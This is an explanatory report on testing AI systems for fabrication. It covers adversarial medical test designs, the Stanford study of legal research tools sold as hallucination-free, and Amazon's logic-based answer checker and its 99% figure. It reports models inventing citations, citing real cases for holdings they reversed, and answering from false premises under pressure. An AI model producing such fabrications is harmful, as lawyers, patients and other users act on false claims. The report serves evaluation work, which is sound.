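Adversarial testing means deliberately trying to make a system fail. To test for fabrication, the tester can take tasks that users actually bring and write two versions of each, one sound and one with a planted fault. If the fault is an invented item, someone who knows the subject should confirm that it doesn't exist. The tester then writes down what will count as a failure and runs both versions in fresh sessions, with and without the wrapper.

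| Fault | Example | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | Ask for the usual dose of an invented drug | Question whether the drug exists |
| Unanswerable question | Ask for a blood group that the record omits | Point out that the record omits it |
| Missing document | Ask for a summary of a letter that nobody attached | Ask for the letter |
| Contradictory documents | Supply two letters with different doses | Report both doses and the conflict |
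| Exact citation | Ask for the article and page that support a claim | Give a real source that supports it, or decline |
| Pressure to answer | Demand one number without caveats | Keep the uncertainty |
| Long conversation | Introduce a false detail early and rely on it much later | Correct it before using it |

A wrapper tested only on missing documents could look much safer than it is. Madiraju points out that most tests of unanswerable questions remove a fact and check whether the model declines, whereas retrieval errors and users' mistakes usually supply a wrong fact. In one experiment, he deleted an intermediate value late in a worked solution, and a small model still recovered the right answer 98% of the time. When he replaced the value with a wrong one, the model recovered the right answer only 35% of the time.

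Tests that involve pressure or long conversations need scripts fixed in advance, so that the system faces the same amount of persistence with and without the wrapper. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026) uses such scripts, including one with an insistent user, to test medical models that interpret images.

A citation check needs three outcomes: verified, not found, and not assessed because the lookup failed. Allaf and Ozcan used these outcomes when they looked up each citation in two databases. Counting the failed lookups as fabrications raised the share of answers with some hallucination from 74.2% to 89.8%. A citation that the databases don't contain may also be a real book or guideline. However, in the answers where no citation could be verified, Allaf and Ozcan checked all 143 digital identifiers by hand and found that none existed.

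Grading the rest of an answer is harder, because a model can correct a false assumption and then act on it anyway. *MedRedFlag* (2026) scored these separately on 100 patient questions. GPT-5 addressed a false assumption in 88% of its answers, but in 73% of all answers it still provided what the patient had asked for because of that assumption, so at least 61 of the 100 answers did both. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 were 78% and 60%. A grader who looks only for a correction would pass many answers that could still mislead the patient.

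Automatic grading adds errors, which may be more common for some kinds of items than for others. Madiraju's first scoring program missed 21.3% of the items with usable premises but only 4.0% of those with unusable ones, which made the effect look smaller than it was. Allaf and Ozcan's rule for invented protocols exempted any answer that contained a hedge. Dropping that exemption raised the overall rate of serious error only from 13.0% to 14.4%. But if a wrapper added "please verify this" to every answer, the rule would count no invented protocols, even if the model still invented them.

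### Fixed and adaptive question sets

The Mount Sinai researchers wrote their cases in advance and gave the same set to every model. This allows a fair comparison between the wrapped and bare systems, and other people can repeat the test, but builders can also tune a wrapper to the cases. Respan advises developers to run the Mount Sinai protocol after every change to a prompt or model. That is a good way to notice when something gets worse, but once builders have edited the prompt in response to the failures, the cases are no longer a held-out test, meaning one whose questions they haven't seen or used.

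In an adaptive test, the testers write new questions after seeing the system's answers. Defences that pass fixed tests often do worse against adaptive ones. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, automated adaptive testing for medical exam questions. For each model, their program took 100 questions that the model had answered correctly and altered them over up to five rounds, basing each change on the model's earlier replies. The median model ended up getting 94% of them wrong, and the most resistant model 69%. These figures measure wrong exam answers, not hallucinations, which the study tested with a fixed set.

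An adaptive failure rate means little without the testers' budget. If a system fails 43% of the time in any one round, and the rounds are independent, a tester limited to one round would report a 43% failure rate, while a tester with five rounds would see at least one failure 94% of the time (1 − 0.57⁵). The report should therefore state the number of testers, the hours they spent, the number of attempts allowed per question, and whether they could read the wrapper's instructions.

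It should also state the stopping rule. Pan and colleagues' program stopped working on a question when the model failed or the rounds ran out. Human testers might stop after 40 hours, regardless of what they have found. Stopping the whole test at the first failure would not give a failure rate. If the builders repair the wrapper during the test, the count has to start again.

The log should contain every question in order, with the system's full answer, the version of the model and wrapper, the time and the grade. It must include the attempts that didn't cause an error, because without them a reader can't tell five errors in ten attempts from five in a thousand. If the testers find no errors, the log is most of the evidence. They can't use the rule of three to put an upper limit on the error rate, because the questions depend on one another. They can report only that certain people found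 no errors with a certain amount of effort.

Some fixed question sets are built adaptively. *Cancer-Myth* (2025) used one model to write patient questions based on a misconception about cancer, a second to answer them and a third to check whether the answers corrected the misconception. Cancer doctors then verified the questions. If testers keep only the questions that a particular model gets wrong, that model will necessarily score poorly on them. A fair comparison needs new questions, or at least a model that wasn't used to choose them.

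### Adversarial rates and everyday rates

Critics say tests like these exaggerate the danger, because doctors don't normally make up diseases on purpose when they use AI. Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, reviewed 33 studies and judged that only 11 mimicked plausible clinical use. They judged that the Mount Sinai study did not, because it intentionally misrepresented facts. Allaf and Ozcan also warn that the rates they report don't show how often models hallucinate in ordinary use.

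The objection is right that the 66% is the failure rate when a case contains an invented detail, and that it doesn't measure how often that happens. Respan compares it with the 1.47% that Asgari and colleagues found in clinical notes, but this overstates the contrast because the 1.47% is a share of sentences, while the 66% is a share of whole cases.

Chang and colleagues argue that stress tests and realistic tests measure different things and that evaluators need both. False details also reach clinical software by accident, through patients' faulty memories, mistakes at handover and incomplete records. The reviewers accept tests based on such errors as realistic, and classed *Cancer-Myth* that way. In a later study, which the University of Nebraska Medical Center summarises, Omar's group planted fabricated information in hospital discharge notes and social media posts as well as in simulated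 cases.

Simple arithmetic connects the two rates. If a share *q* of everyday questions contains a false detail, then

everyday rate = *q* × (rate with a false detail) + (1 − *q*) × (rate without one).

As an illustration, Allaf and Ozcan's serious error rates of 26.7% with a false detail and 1.8% without one would give an everyday rate of about 2.0% if one question in a hundred contained a false detail. A wrapper that halved the errors on those questions, and changed nothing else, would lower the everyday rate only to 1.9%. If one question in ten contained a false detail, the same wrapper would lower it from 4.3% to 3.0%. A vendor can therefore truthfully advertise a large improvement on a stress test even if few users would notice the difference. The stress test still matters to patients whose records contain errors. To judge what the wrapper is worth, a buyer needs both error rates and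 an estimate of how often questions contain a false detail.

The rate of fabrication on ordinary tasks should be measured separately, since those tasks can be hard too. *RxScribe Bench* (2026) tested models on reading Indian outpatient prescriptions with no planted details. GPT-5.6 produced about three fabrications per run and Claude Opus 5 nearly four. Most of the fabrications about medicines involved the drug's generic name, which the model had to infer because the prescription didn't give it.

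## Legal research tools sold as free of hallucinations

The one-line caution in the Mount Sinai test gave the models only an instruction, while a wrapper with retrieval also gives them new information. Starting in 2023, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two companies that dominate legal research in the United States, sold retrieval systems to lawyers with promises about hallucination that differed considerably in scope.

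### What the companies promised

According to ABA Journal's *LexisNexis announces new generative artificial intelligence platform*, when LexisNexis announced Lexis+ AI in May 2023, its product chief, Pfeifer, conceded that no generative AI platform was "hallucination-free". By 25 October, when the product went on general sale, the company was advertising "hallucination-free linked legal citations" (LexisNexis, 2023).

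That promise covers citations that link to a document in the company's database. Such a citation can't point to an invented case, because there would be no document to open. The promise doesn't cover what the answer says about the case, or any statement without a citation. The LexisNexis launch announcement claimed only that the product "minimizes the risk" of invented content in general. The headline of LawSites' *LexisNexis Rolls Out Lexis+ AI for General Availability, Promising Hallucination-Free Answers* (2023) applied the promise to answers instead of citations, although the article kept the narrower wording.

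Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought in August 2023, went further by claiming that its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts", a claim about the whole answer. Casetext said engineers had instructed the system to answer from passages in the legal database or not at all, "leaving no opportunity for CoCounsel to hallucinate". But a model can hallucinate despite an instruction, as DeepSeek-V3 did when it gave three wrong birthdays.

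Thomson Reuters made its own claim for Westlaw, its main research service, in *Legal research meets generative AI*. The article describes hallucinations as plausible but completely false responses and continues, "We avoid that by relying on the trusted content within Westlaw". It also tells lawyers to read the linked documents before relying on an answer. In a 2024 interview, a company executive seemed to use "hallucination" only for invented cases, statutes and regulations. A real case with its outcome reversed would be a hallucination under the article's definition but apparently not under the executive's.

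### A test with the questions fixed in advance

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) reports the first preregistered test of these products. The researchers, at Stanford and Yale, registered their questions on 22 March 2024, before running them, so that they couldn't later keep only the questions that produced errors. They rephrased a few during the test to get more factual answers, but report that leaving those out hardly changes the results.

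| Type of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | Questions from preparation for the bar exam, which licenses lawyers |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Whether employers in one federal circuit must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult |
| False premise | 22 | A request for a case in which a pedestrian stole sunlight from solar panels by absorbing it |
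| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the majority opinion in a named case |

The researchers took 40 of the 202 questions unchanged from existing collections and wrote or adapted the others. They pasted each question by hand into a new conversation.

Magesh and colleagues count an answer as hallucinated if any part of it is false or cites a source for something the source doesn't support. They count refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete. Only a correct answer with valid support counts as accurate.

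People with legal expertise graded every answer. To check the grading, a fourth grader, working only from the written rules, marked 48 answers again and agreed with the original grade on 85.4%, or 41 of them. Some agreement would occur by chance, so the researchers also report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Their value of 0.77 implies that the graders would have agreed about 37% of the time by chance, and that they achieved roughly three-quarters of the possible improvement over that. This agreement is high enough to show that the hallucination rate isn't close to zero, especially since the researchers checked every hallucination a second time.

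| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 45% |

The last column is calculated by dividing figures from the other columns. It changes the ranking because Ask Practical Law AI, which otherwise looks as safe as Lexis+ AI, seldom gives a complete answer. With 202 questions, the 95% intervals are about 12% to 23% for Lexis+ AI and 27% to 40% for Westlaw, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

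Answer length explains some of the gap. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219, and a longer answer has more chances to include an error. If Lexis+ AI had made errors at the same rate per word but written as much as Westlaw, its 21% would have risen to about 31%, still well below Westlaw's 44%. Ask Practical Law AI wrote the shortest answers, averaging 175 words, but its complete answers contained errors at least as often as Westlaw's.

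The researchers also put the same questions to GPT-4 without retrieval, and it hallucinated more often than any of the three products. Since Westlaw's tool appears to run on GPT-4, this is close to a test of one model with and without its wrapper. However, the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which encourages guessing and may make retrieval look better than it is. GPT-4 also answered more of the questions. When the two Thomson Reuters products answered, they were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4, so part of their apparent advantage came from abstaining.

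The tools handled false premises surprisingly well, given how often planted details misled models in the medical tests. They were most accurate on the 22 questions with false premises, and agreement with a mistaken user contributed to at most 6% of any product's hallucinations. The marking helped a little, because these were the only questions on which a refusal counted as correct if it mentioned that the search had found nothing relevant. The form of the questions may also have helped, since many asked for a case that supports a false proposition, and a search that finds no such case suggests the proposition is wrong.

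### A real case that held the opposite

One question was whether a bank's taking over the property that secured a fraudulent loan counts as returning part of the money. Westlaw's tool answered that it does and that the Supreme Court had established this in *Robers v. United States*. The case is real, but the court held the opposite in 2014. It ruled that the law's phrase about returned property refers to the money the bank lost, not to the collateral.

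A program that checks whether citations exist would find the decision by its name and number and approve the answer. A program that also searched the decision for the tool's quoted words, "any part", would find those too. Checking whether a later court had overruled *Robers* wouldn't help either, because the case's status isn't the problem. To catch the error, a checker has to work out what the court decided and compare it with the sentence in the answer.

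Checking that cited cases exist therefore catches invented cases but misses real ones cited for points they don't support. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could link to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school desegregation case, in answer to every question, and its citations would still be "hallucination-free" in the narrow sense that the case exists. They also argue that miscited real cases can be more dangerous than invented ones, because someone has to read the case to find the error, not just look it up.

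Lexis+ AI made similar mistakes. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered a real case that a different judge had decided. In another answer, it presented a rule about searching cars as still good law and cited the decision that had overturned it. Magesh and colleagues also mention a 2024 report of Lexis+ AI citing cases from 2025, so even the narrow promise may not always have held.

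The causes of hallucinations differed between products. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations. For Westlaw, the most common cause was faulty reasoning, which contributed to 61%. The model often made these reasoning errors even when it had relevant documents, so a better search program would do little to prevent them.

One of Westlaw's checks may have made matters worse by removing the evidence that a statement was wrong while leaving the statement in the answer. Westlaw's database puts a red flag on cases that are no longer good law on some point. The researchers found answers that relied on overruled cases without citing them, and suspect that the system wrote the statement first and then suppressed the flagged citation.

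*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes a stricter test of support, in which a source must justify the statement for the relevant jurisdiction, date, court and stage of proceedings. A decision can contain the statement word for word and still fail this test, for instance if the passage reports a losing party's argument. Grading to that standard requires a lawyer to check every citation.

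### The dispute over access

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, didn't include Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access, so the researchers tested Ask Practical Law AI, which searches the company's practice guides instead of cases and statutes. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding that AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reports the company's complaint that Ask Practical Law AI wasn't intended to be used this way. Greg Lambert, a law firm's knowledge officer, also said the researchers should have tested the actual research tool.

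Thomson Reuters' objection to the choice of Practical Law was fair regarding the product's low rate of complete answers, because a tool without case law can't answer many questions about case law. But the company had marketed Practical Law as helping lawyers "deliver accurate answers quickly" in all major practice areas, and it had withheld access to Westlaw, the product it wanted judged. It granted access after the first results appeared. The researchers ran the questions on Westlaw between 23 and 27 May, and it hallucinated about twice as often as Practical Law.

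Thomson Reuters responded to the retest in a post by Mike Dahn, then head of Westlaw product management. He wrote that the tool was about 90% accurate in the company's own tests, which used hundreds of real customer questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior one settled disagreements. That is a respectable procedure, but the post doesn't include the questions, a definition of accuracy or a count of refusals, so an outsider can't compare the 90% with the study's 42%.

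Dahn suggested that the study had included types of question that customers rarely ask, something only the vendors would know. Magesh and colleagues concede that they chose difficult questions and that their rates don't estimate how often lawyers encounter hallucinations in daily work. But unusual questions don't fully explain the errors. The tools did best on questions with false premises, probably the oddest in the set, and often made errors on ordinary legal research.

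Even the company's own accuracy figure implies many errors. Thomson Reuters (2024) reported in August that customers had submitted over 1.5 million questions. At 90% accuracy, about 150,000 of the answers would have been inaccurate. The company argued that lawyers find an occasional error acceptable because they check the primary sources anyway. This supports the tool's usefulness, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim "we avoid that".

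LexisNexis told the news service Law360 Pulse (Lerner) that nobody had contacted the company before the study and that its internal research showed a lower hallucination rate. It did not publish that rate or the research method with its reply. Yet LexisNexis (2024) also used the study in its marketing, comparing its own 65% accuracy with the 18% then reported for Ask Practical Law AI.

LexisNexis's terms forbid automated queries, which is one reason Magesh and colleagues used 202 questions rather than several thousand. Testing a product also reveals the questions to its maker, who could then fix those particular answers. The researchers kept a random half of their data unpublished so that a later test would have questions that were still fairly fresh.

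### Edited promises and ageing results

In June 2026, Damien Charlotin, who maintains a database of court cases involving AI hallucinations, compared old and current versions of vendors' web pages. He expected to find that vendors had once promised tools free of hallucinations and later backed away from the promise, but his results, given in LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*, were more mixed.

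LexisNexis provided the clearest example of a vendor softening its claims. It replaced "Hallucination-Free" with "Trustworthy" in the title of a 2024 post, "How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations", and removed the opening paragraph. Somebody in an American court case had quoted that paragraph to explain why they relied on the tool, and the attorney was fined $3,500. The Australian version of the post still has the old text. LexisNexis spoke of reducing hallucinations when describing the product's successor, Protégé, and Thomson Reuters did the same for CoCounsel. vLex replaced a passage about safeguarding against hallucination with the slogan "Trust but verify". Charlotin found little sign that Harvey, another early vendor, had ever promised perfection. Harvey published a hallucination rate and its own benchmark.

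Charlotin looked only at written marketing, so he may have missed bolder claims. He quotes one lawyer who blamed assurances given in a vendor's training sessions. But the written marketing he reviewed is consistent with later statements by Thomson Reuters. Thomson Reuters (2025) acknowledged that no AI system is entirely free from the possibility of inaccuracies, and Thomson Reuters (2026) advertises CoCounsel Legal as "Built for Verification at Every Stage".

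Charlotin is equally critical of people who still use the Stanford rates against vendors. He considers the study very good but outdated, and calls citing it this way in 2026 "foolish and cringe". The 17% figure described a superseded product almost from the start, because LexisNexis released a second generation of Lexis+ AI soon after the researchers finished testing the first. The journal accepted the article in March 2025, nearly a year after most of the tests. Even so, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) states in the present tense that legal retrieval systems hallucinate at rates of 17% to 33%.

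He also claims that tools are now much better, which is plausible, but he gives no measurement. Newer models don't guarantee improvement. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently, and GPT-5.1 did worse than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. The old study remains good evidence about the promises of 2023 and 2024, because it tested the products sold with those promises. But neither that study nor a general impression of improvement can establish the hallucination rate of a product on sale now.

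*From Process to Evidence* (2026) observes that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly while the field changes quickly, and that the existing ones measure different tasks. Counts of court cases are little help in estimating the error rate of any legal product. The tracker cited in *Commit or Abstain?* lists 2,203 matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026, but many of the errors come from general chatbots, and lawyers and litigants now use AI far more than they used to.

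### Specialised tools and general models

In October 2025, Vals AI, an American company that evaluates AI systems, published *VLAIR*, which compares three specialised legal research tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT and a group of lawyers working without generative AI. Law firms supplied 200 questions with reference answers. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each response without knowing who or what had written it.

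The specialised products scored between 78% and 81% on accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. With about 200 questions, differences that small are not meaningful. The specialised products scored 6 points higher on average for citation quality. ChatGPT also had a form of retrieval, through web search, so this advantage probably reflects the specialised products' legal databases. The lawyers had the lowest overall score, 69% against 74% to 78% for the AI products, partly because their short answers left out points that the reference answers contained.

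The graders awarded up to three points for accuracy, and an answer could lose a point for an omission, so an accuracy of 80% here doesn't mean that 20% of answers contained a hallucination. The accuracy comparison also covers only cases where the products responded. Midpage failed to return anything three times for technical reasons and couldn't find the right documents another eight times.

The choice of products limits the result more than the scoring does. Vals AI tests products only with the vendor's consent and lets vendors withdraw before publication. Lexis+ AI was part of its first report, in February 2025, but withdrew from everything except legal research, according to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*. Vals AI then moved legal research to the later study, which includes neither Lexis+ AI nor any Thomson Reuters product. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals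 Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then didn't want its results made public. If companies withdraw when they do badly, the published scores will overstate how well the market as a whole performs. Vals AI also discloses that one or more of the companies tested are its customers.

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent test that included both large vendors, though for a narrower task. It tested the features that Westlaw and LexisNexis sell for surveying state laws on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the 50 states. In the table below, precision is the share of "yes" answers that were right, and recall is the share of existing laws that the tool found.

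| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "yes" every time | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| Best general model with ordinary retrieval | 66% | 57% | 81% |
| STARA, the researchers' own tool | 83% | 76% | 87% |

Westlaw's tool answered "yes" too readily, and Lexis+ AI missed most of the laws. A general model with ordinary retrieval, from an earlier study, scored slightly higher than either. Westlaw's errors resembled the one about *Robers*. When asked whether states may deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits, the tool wrongly named 20 states, often because it misread real statutes about child support or other debts.

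The researchers' group built STARA, the winning tool. They found that the answer key, which came from government lawyers, omitted many provisions. Of STARA's 181 apparent false "yes" answers, 135 were right, and counting them as correct raised its accuracy to 92%. The researchers made that full correction only for STARA. In a sample of three questions, 5 of Westlaw's 47 apparent false "yes" answers and 3 of Lexis+ AI's 8 also proved right, so the commercial scores are somewhat uncertain too. Westlaw's 300-character limit on questions, which customers would also face, forced the researchers to cut the background they gave it.

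Thomson Reuters now has its own benchmark. In *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*, Alexander (2026) describes experienced attorneys reviewing CoCounsel Legal on 50 complex tasks. The tasks are realistic, which addresses Dahn's complaint about unusual questions, but the company chose them. Even if the attorneys found no errors in the 50 tasks, the true failure rate could be as high as 5.8%.

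None of these tests repeats the 2024 questions on current versions of Lexis+ AI or Westlaw's assistant, so they can't show how far the hallucination rates of 17% and 33% have fallen. In the best comparison with general models, specialised tools were equally accurate and modestly better on sources. But Vals AI collected those answers in July 2025, and OpenAI has replaced its models several times since, so Charlotin's objection to the Stanford figures is beginning to apply to these results too.

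Research systems give some idea of how newer models handle legal documents. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, compared eight combinations of search program and model on 317 questions about European data protection law and a French-language civil code. They counted an answer as hallucinated if the evidence didn't support at least one of its claims. The best combination, GPT-5 with BM25 keyword search, hallucinated in 20.1% of answers on data protection and 8.3% on the civil code. The worst, which used a small Llama model, reached 48.3% on data protection. Only about 1.5% of the best combination's individual claims on data protection were unsupported, but its answers contained 18 claims on average.

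The civil code figures need caution. A stricter count, which is supposed to include only claims that the evidence contradicts, gives 16.6% for the same system, which is higher than the broader count. That can't happen if both counts use the same evidence, so either they use different comparisons or one is wrong. GPT-5's data protection figures don't have this problem, and they show how much the results depend on the wrapper. When Das and colleagues kept GPT-5 but replaced the keyword search with one that matches passages by meaning, the share of answers with an unsupported claim rose from 20.1% to 36.2%, even though the answers contained only about half as many claims.

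## Amazon's logic-based checks and the figure of 99%

A checker would have had to work out what the source implies and compare that with the answer to catch Westlaw's error about *Robers*. In August 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, released for general sale a wrapper that attempts this for company rulebooks. The product, Automated Reasoning checks, is one of the safeguards AWS sells to businesses that run chatbots. AWS's launch post, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), also promised "provable assurance" in detecting hallucinations but didn't define verification accuracy.

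A shorter notice, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), gave the figure as "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) used almost the same words ten months later. Taken literally, this wording describes recall, the share of correct responses that the checker approves. In the evaluation that Amazon's own researchers published, recall was 14.9%, and the 99% figure was for a different measure.

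That evaluation appears in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, nearly all of whom work at AWS. An earlier version, by Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, came out in November 2025, three months after the launch, so the advertised figure may come from a different, unpublished test.

### From a policy document to a verdict

The system works in two stages. The first happens once for each document. A language model reads the policy section by section and translates its rules into a formal language with named variables, such as one for whether a visit falls in the low season. A person can then inspect, test and correct these rules. The second stage runs each time the chatbot answers a question. Language models translate the question and answer into the same variables, separating the premises (what the user has said about the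 situation) from the claim. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all be true at once, then checks whether the claim follows from the premises and the rules.

The paper illustrates this with a park's admission rules. Regular admission costs $50, and the low-season fee is 75% of that. Seniors get 40% off, but any discount adds a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half the fee with credits, which are worth $1 each and sold in packs of five at 60 cents per credit. Anyone who uses credits gets at most 25% off. A 10% tax applies to the final expense. A senior with $35.40 asks about visiting in the low season, and the chatbot replies that this isn't enough.

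| | Without credits | With 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the senior discount | $22.50 | $28.13 |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.13 |
| What the visitor spends | $32.50 | $23.13 in cash and $9.00 on credits |
| With 10% tax | $35.75 | $35.34 |

The visitor can afford the trip by using credits, with six cents to spare. When the researchers asked two language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, to judge the chatbot's wrong answer, both approved it. Both dismissed the credits because using them reduces the discount.

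The solver instead looks for any situation that fits the rules and the premises but makes the claim false. If *M* stands for the rules, *P* for the premises and *C* for the claim, the claim follows only when

*M* and *P* and not-*C*

cannot all be true together. Here they can, because the visitor might buy 15 credits, so the system withholds approval and gives that purchase as a counterexample. The full list of verdicts is as follows.

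| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Valid | The claim follows from the rules and premises. |
| Invalid | The claim contradicts them. |
| Satisfiable | The claim could be true or false, depending on facts that nobody has stated. |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules. |
| Translation ambiguous | The translations don't agree well enough. |
| No translations | The policy has no variables for the text. |
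| Too complex | The text or its translation is too long. |

The park answer comes out as "satisfiable", since the visitor hasn't said whether they would buy credits.

The solver's step is exact, but the translation before it can introduce errors. To reduce them, three language models translate the same question and answer, and the solver checks whether their translations agree logically. By default, all three must agree before the system can approve a claim.

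Even then, a "valid" verdict covers only what the policy's variables capture, according to AWS's documentation page *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* Its example is a student who claims the right to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. The checker might approve this claim if no variable records whether the note is genuine. The verdict also means only that the answer is faithful to the policy, which may be out of date. The service only reports its verdicts, so the customer's own software has to decide whether the user sees the answer.

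### What the 99% measures

For their main test, the researchers used ConditionalQA, a set of questions about long documents in which many answers hold only under stated conditions. They took 377 correct answers and 14 questions that the documents can't answer. They then made 172 faulty answers by altering correct ones, for instance by removing a necessary condition or reversing a yes or no. This gave 563 items based on 59 documents. Nobody corrected the automatically translated rules beforehand. Because language models may translate the same text differently each time, the researchers ran every item three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions.

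| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved as valid | 169 | 10 | 179 |
| Not approved | 962 | 548 | 1,510 |
| Total | 1,131 | 558 | 1,689 |

"Wrong" here includes incomplete answers and answers to the unanswerable questions. From these counts,

soundness = 1 − 10 ÷ 1,689 = 99.4%

precision = 169 ÷ 179 = 94.4%

recall = 169 ÷ 1,131 = 14.9%.

The paper defines soundness as one minus the share of all decisions that are false approvals. Every rejection, right or wrong, counts towards soundness, so a checker that approved nothing would score 100%. Ordinary accuracy, the share of decisions that were right, was about 42%.

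The following table adds some of the other methods the researchers ran on the same items. The first and last rows are hypothetical checkers, included for comparison.

| Checker | Soundness | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves nothing | 100% | undefined | 0% |
| LINC, an earlier logic-based research system | 99.9% | 98.7% | 6.6% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% |
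| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 98.4% | 92.2% | 28.0% |
| Language model as judge, three votes, all agreeing | 98.2% | 92.4% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 97.1% | 92.7% | 55.0% |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated samples | 93.0% | 89.2% | 86.3% |
| Approves everything | 67.0% | 67.0% | 100% |

Soundness falls down the table as recall rises. Requiring three translations to agree removed 17 of the 27 false approvals made with one translation, but it also removed 148 of the 317 correct approvals. LINC had even higher soundness, partly because it failed to translate 696 of the 1,689 cases and so couldn't approve them. Amazon's system failed to translate only five.

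The researchers acknowledge that soundness rewards abstention, so they also report recall. They chose soundness over precision after hearing from customers, who run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day and want to know how likely any given request is to receive a wrong approval. They accept low recall because a model can redraft an unapproved answer using the solver's feedback, as they try in a separate experiment, or an employee can take over. A false approval can do real harm, for example by letting a chatbot wrongly tell a borrower that they qualify for a 0% interest rate.

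These are sensible reasons for a bank to prefer a cautious checker. But a person who reads an approved answer needs to know the checker's precision, which is the share of approved answers that are right. About one approved answer in 18 was wrong.

High soundness also doesn't show that the logic is responsible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking, used as a judge, approved 622 right answers and 49 wrong ones. If an operator discarded three-quarters of those approvals at random, about 155 right answers and 12 wrong ones would still be approved. Soundness would be 99.3% and recall about 14%, almost the same as for Amazon's system, with no solver involved. Amazon's system has slightly higher precision than that judge, 94.4% against 92.7%, but it made only ten false approvals, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Its clearer advantage is that it can cite the rules behind an approval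 or give a counterexample that a person can check.

### The same checker on a better chatbot

A third of the answers in the test were wrong, probably far more than a company would tolerate from its chatbot. The checker's precision would be higher with a more accurate chatbot. Suppose the chatbot is wrong 5% of the time, and the checker still approves 14.9% of right answers and 1.8% of wrong ones (10 of 558). Out of 10,000 answers, the checker would approve about 1,420 of the 9,500 right ones and 9 of the 500 wrong ones, for a precision of 99.4%.

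| Chatbot's wrong answers | Precision | Soundness | Soundness if everything is approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% (as in the test) | 94.4% | 99.4% | 67% |
| 20% | 97.1% | 99.6% | 80% |
| 5% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 95% |
| 1% | 99.9% | 99.98% | 99% |

So if the checker performed as it did in the test, Amazon could fairly say that about 99% of approved answers would be right for a chatbot with a 5% error rate. The checker would help in that case, because the error rate would fall from 5% among all answers to about 0.6% among approved ones. But if the chatbot's error rate were 1%, 99% of approved answers would be right even if the checker approved everything.

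The drawback is that the checker doesn't approve most of the correct answers. In the 5% example, it leaves about 8,570 of every 10,000 answers unapproved, and some 8,080 of those are right. An employee who reviewed them all would find nothing wrong with 94%, compared with 95% of the chatbot's unchecked output, so a lack of approval is very weak evidence that an answer is wrong. A company that showed users only approved answers would have a coverage of 14%.

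All these projections assume that the checker would handle a real chatbot's errors as it handled those in the test. The researchers made the faulty answers mechanically, and they list as a limitation that such changes may not fully capture the errors models make in practice. A solver is well suited to catching removed and reversed conditions, because the rules express conditions. A chatbot might instead invent a telephone number or a form that isn't in the policy. If the policy has no variable for it, the checker could approve the rest of the answer without flagging the invention.

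### Three runs of one item

With only ten false approvals, chance could noticeably affect the measured rate. If all 1,689 decisions were independent, the 95% interval for the rate of false approvals would run from 0.28% to 1.09%, which puts soundness between 98.9% and 99.7%. The data therefore favour a figure above 99% but don't exclude one slightly below it.

But the decisions aren't independent, because the researchers asked each question three times. Repeating a question shows whether the system gives the same verdict again, but not how it would handle a different question. If a mistake in the translated rules lets a faulty answer pass, the checker may well approve that answer on all three runs, and those three false approvals are evidence of one weakness. The ten false approvals could have come from anywhere from four to ten questions.

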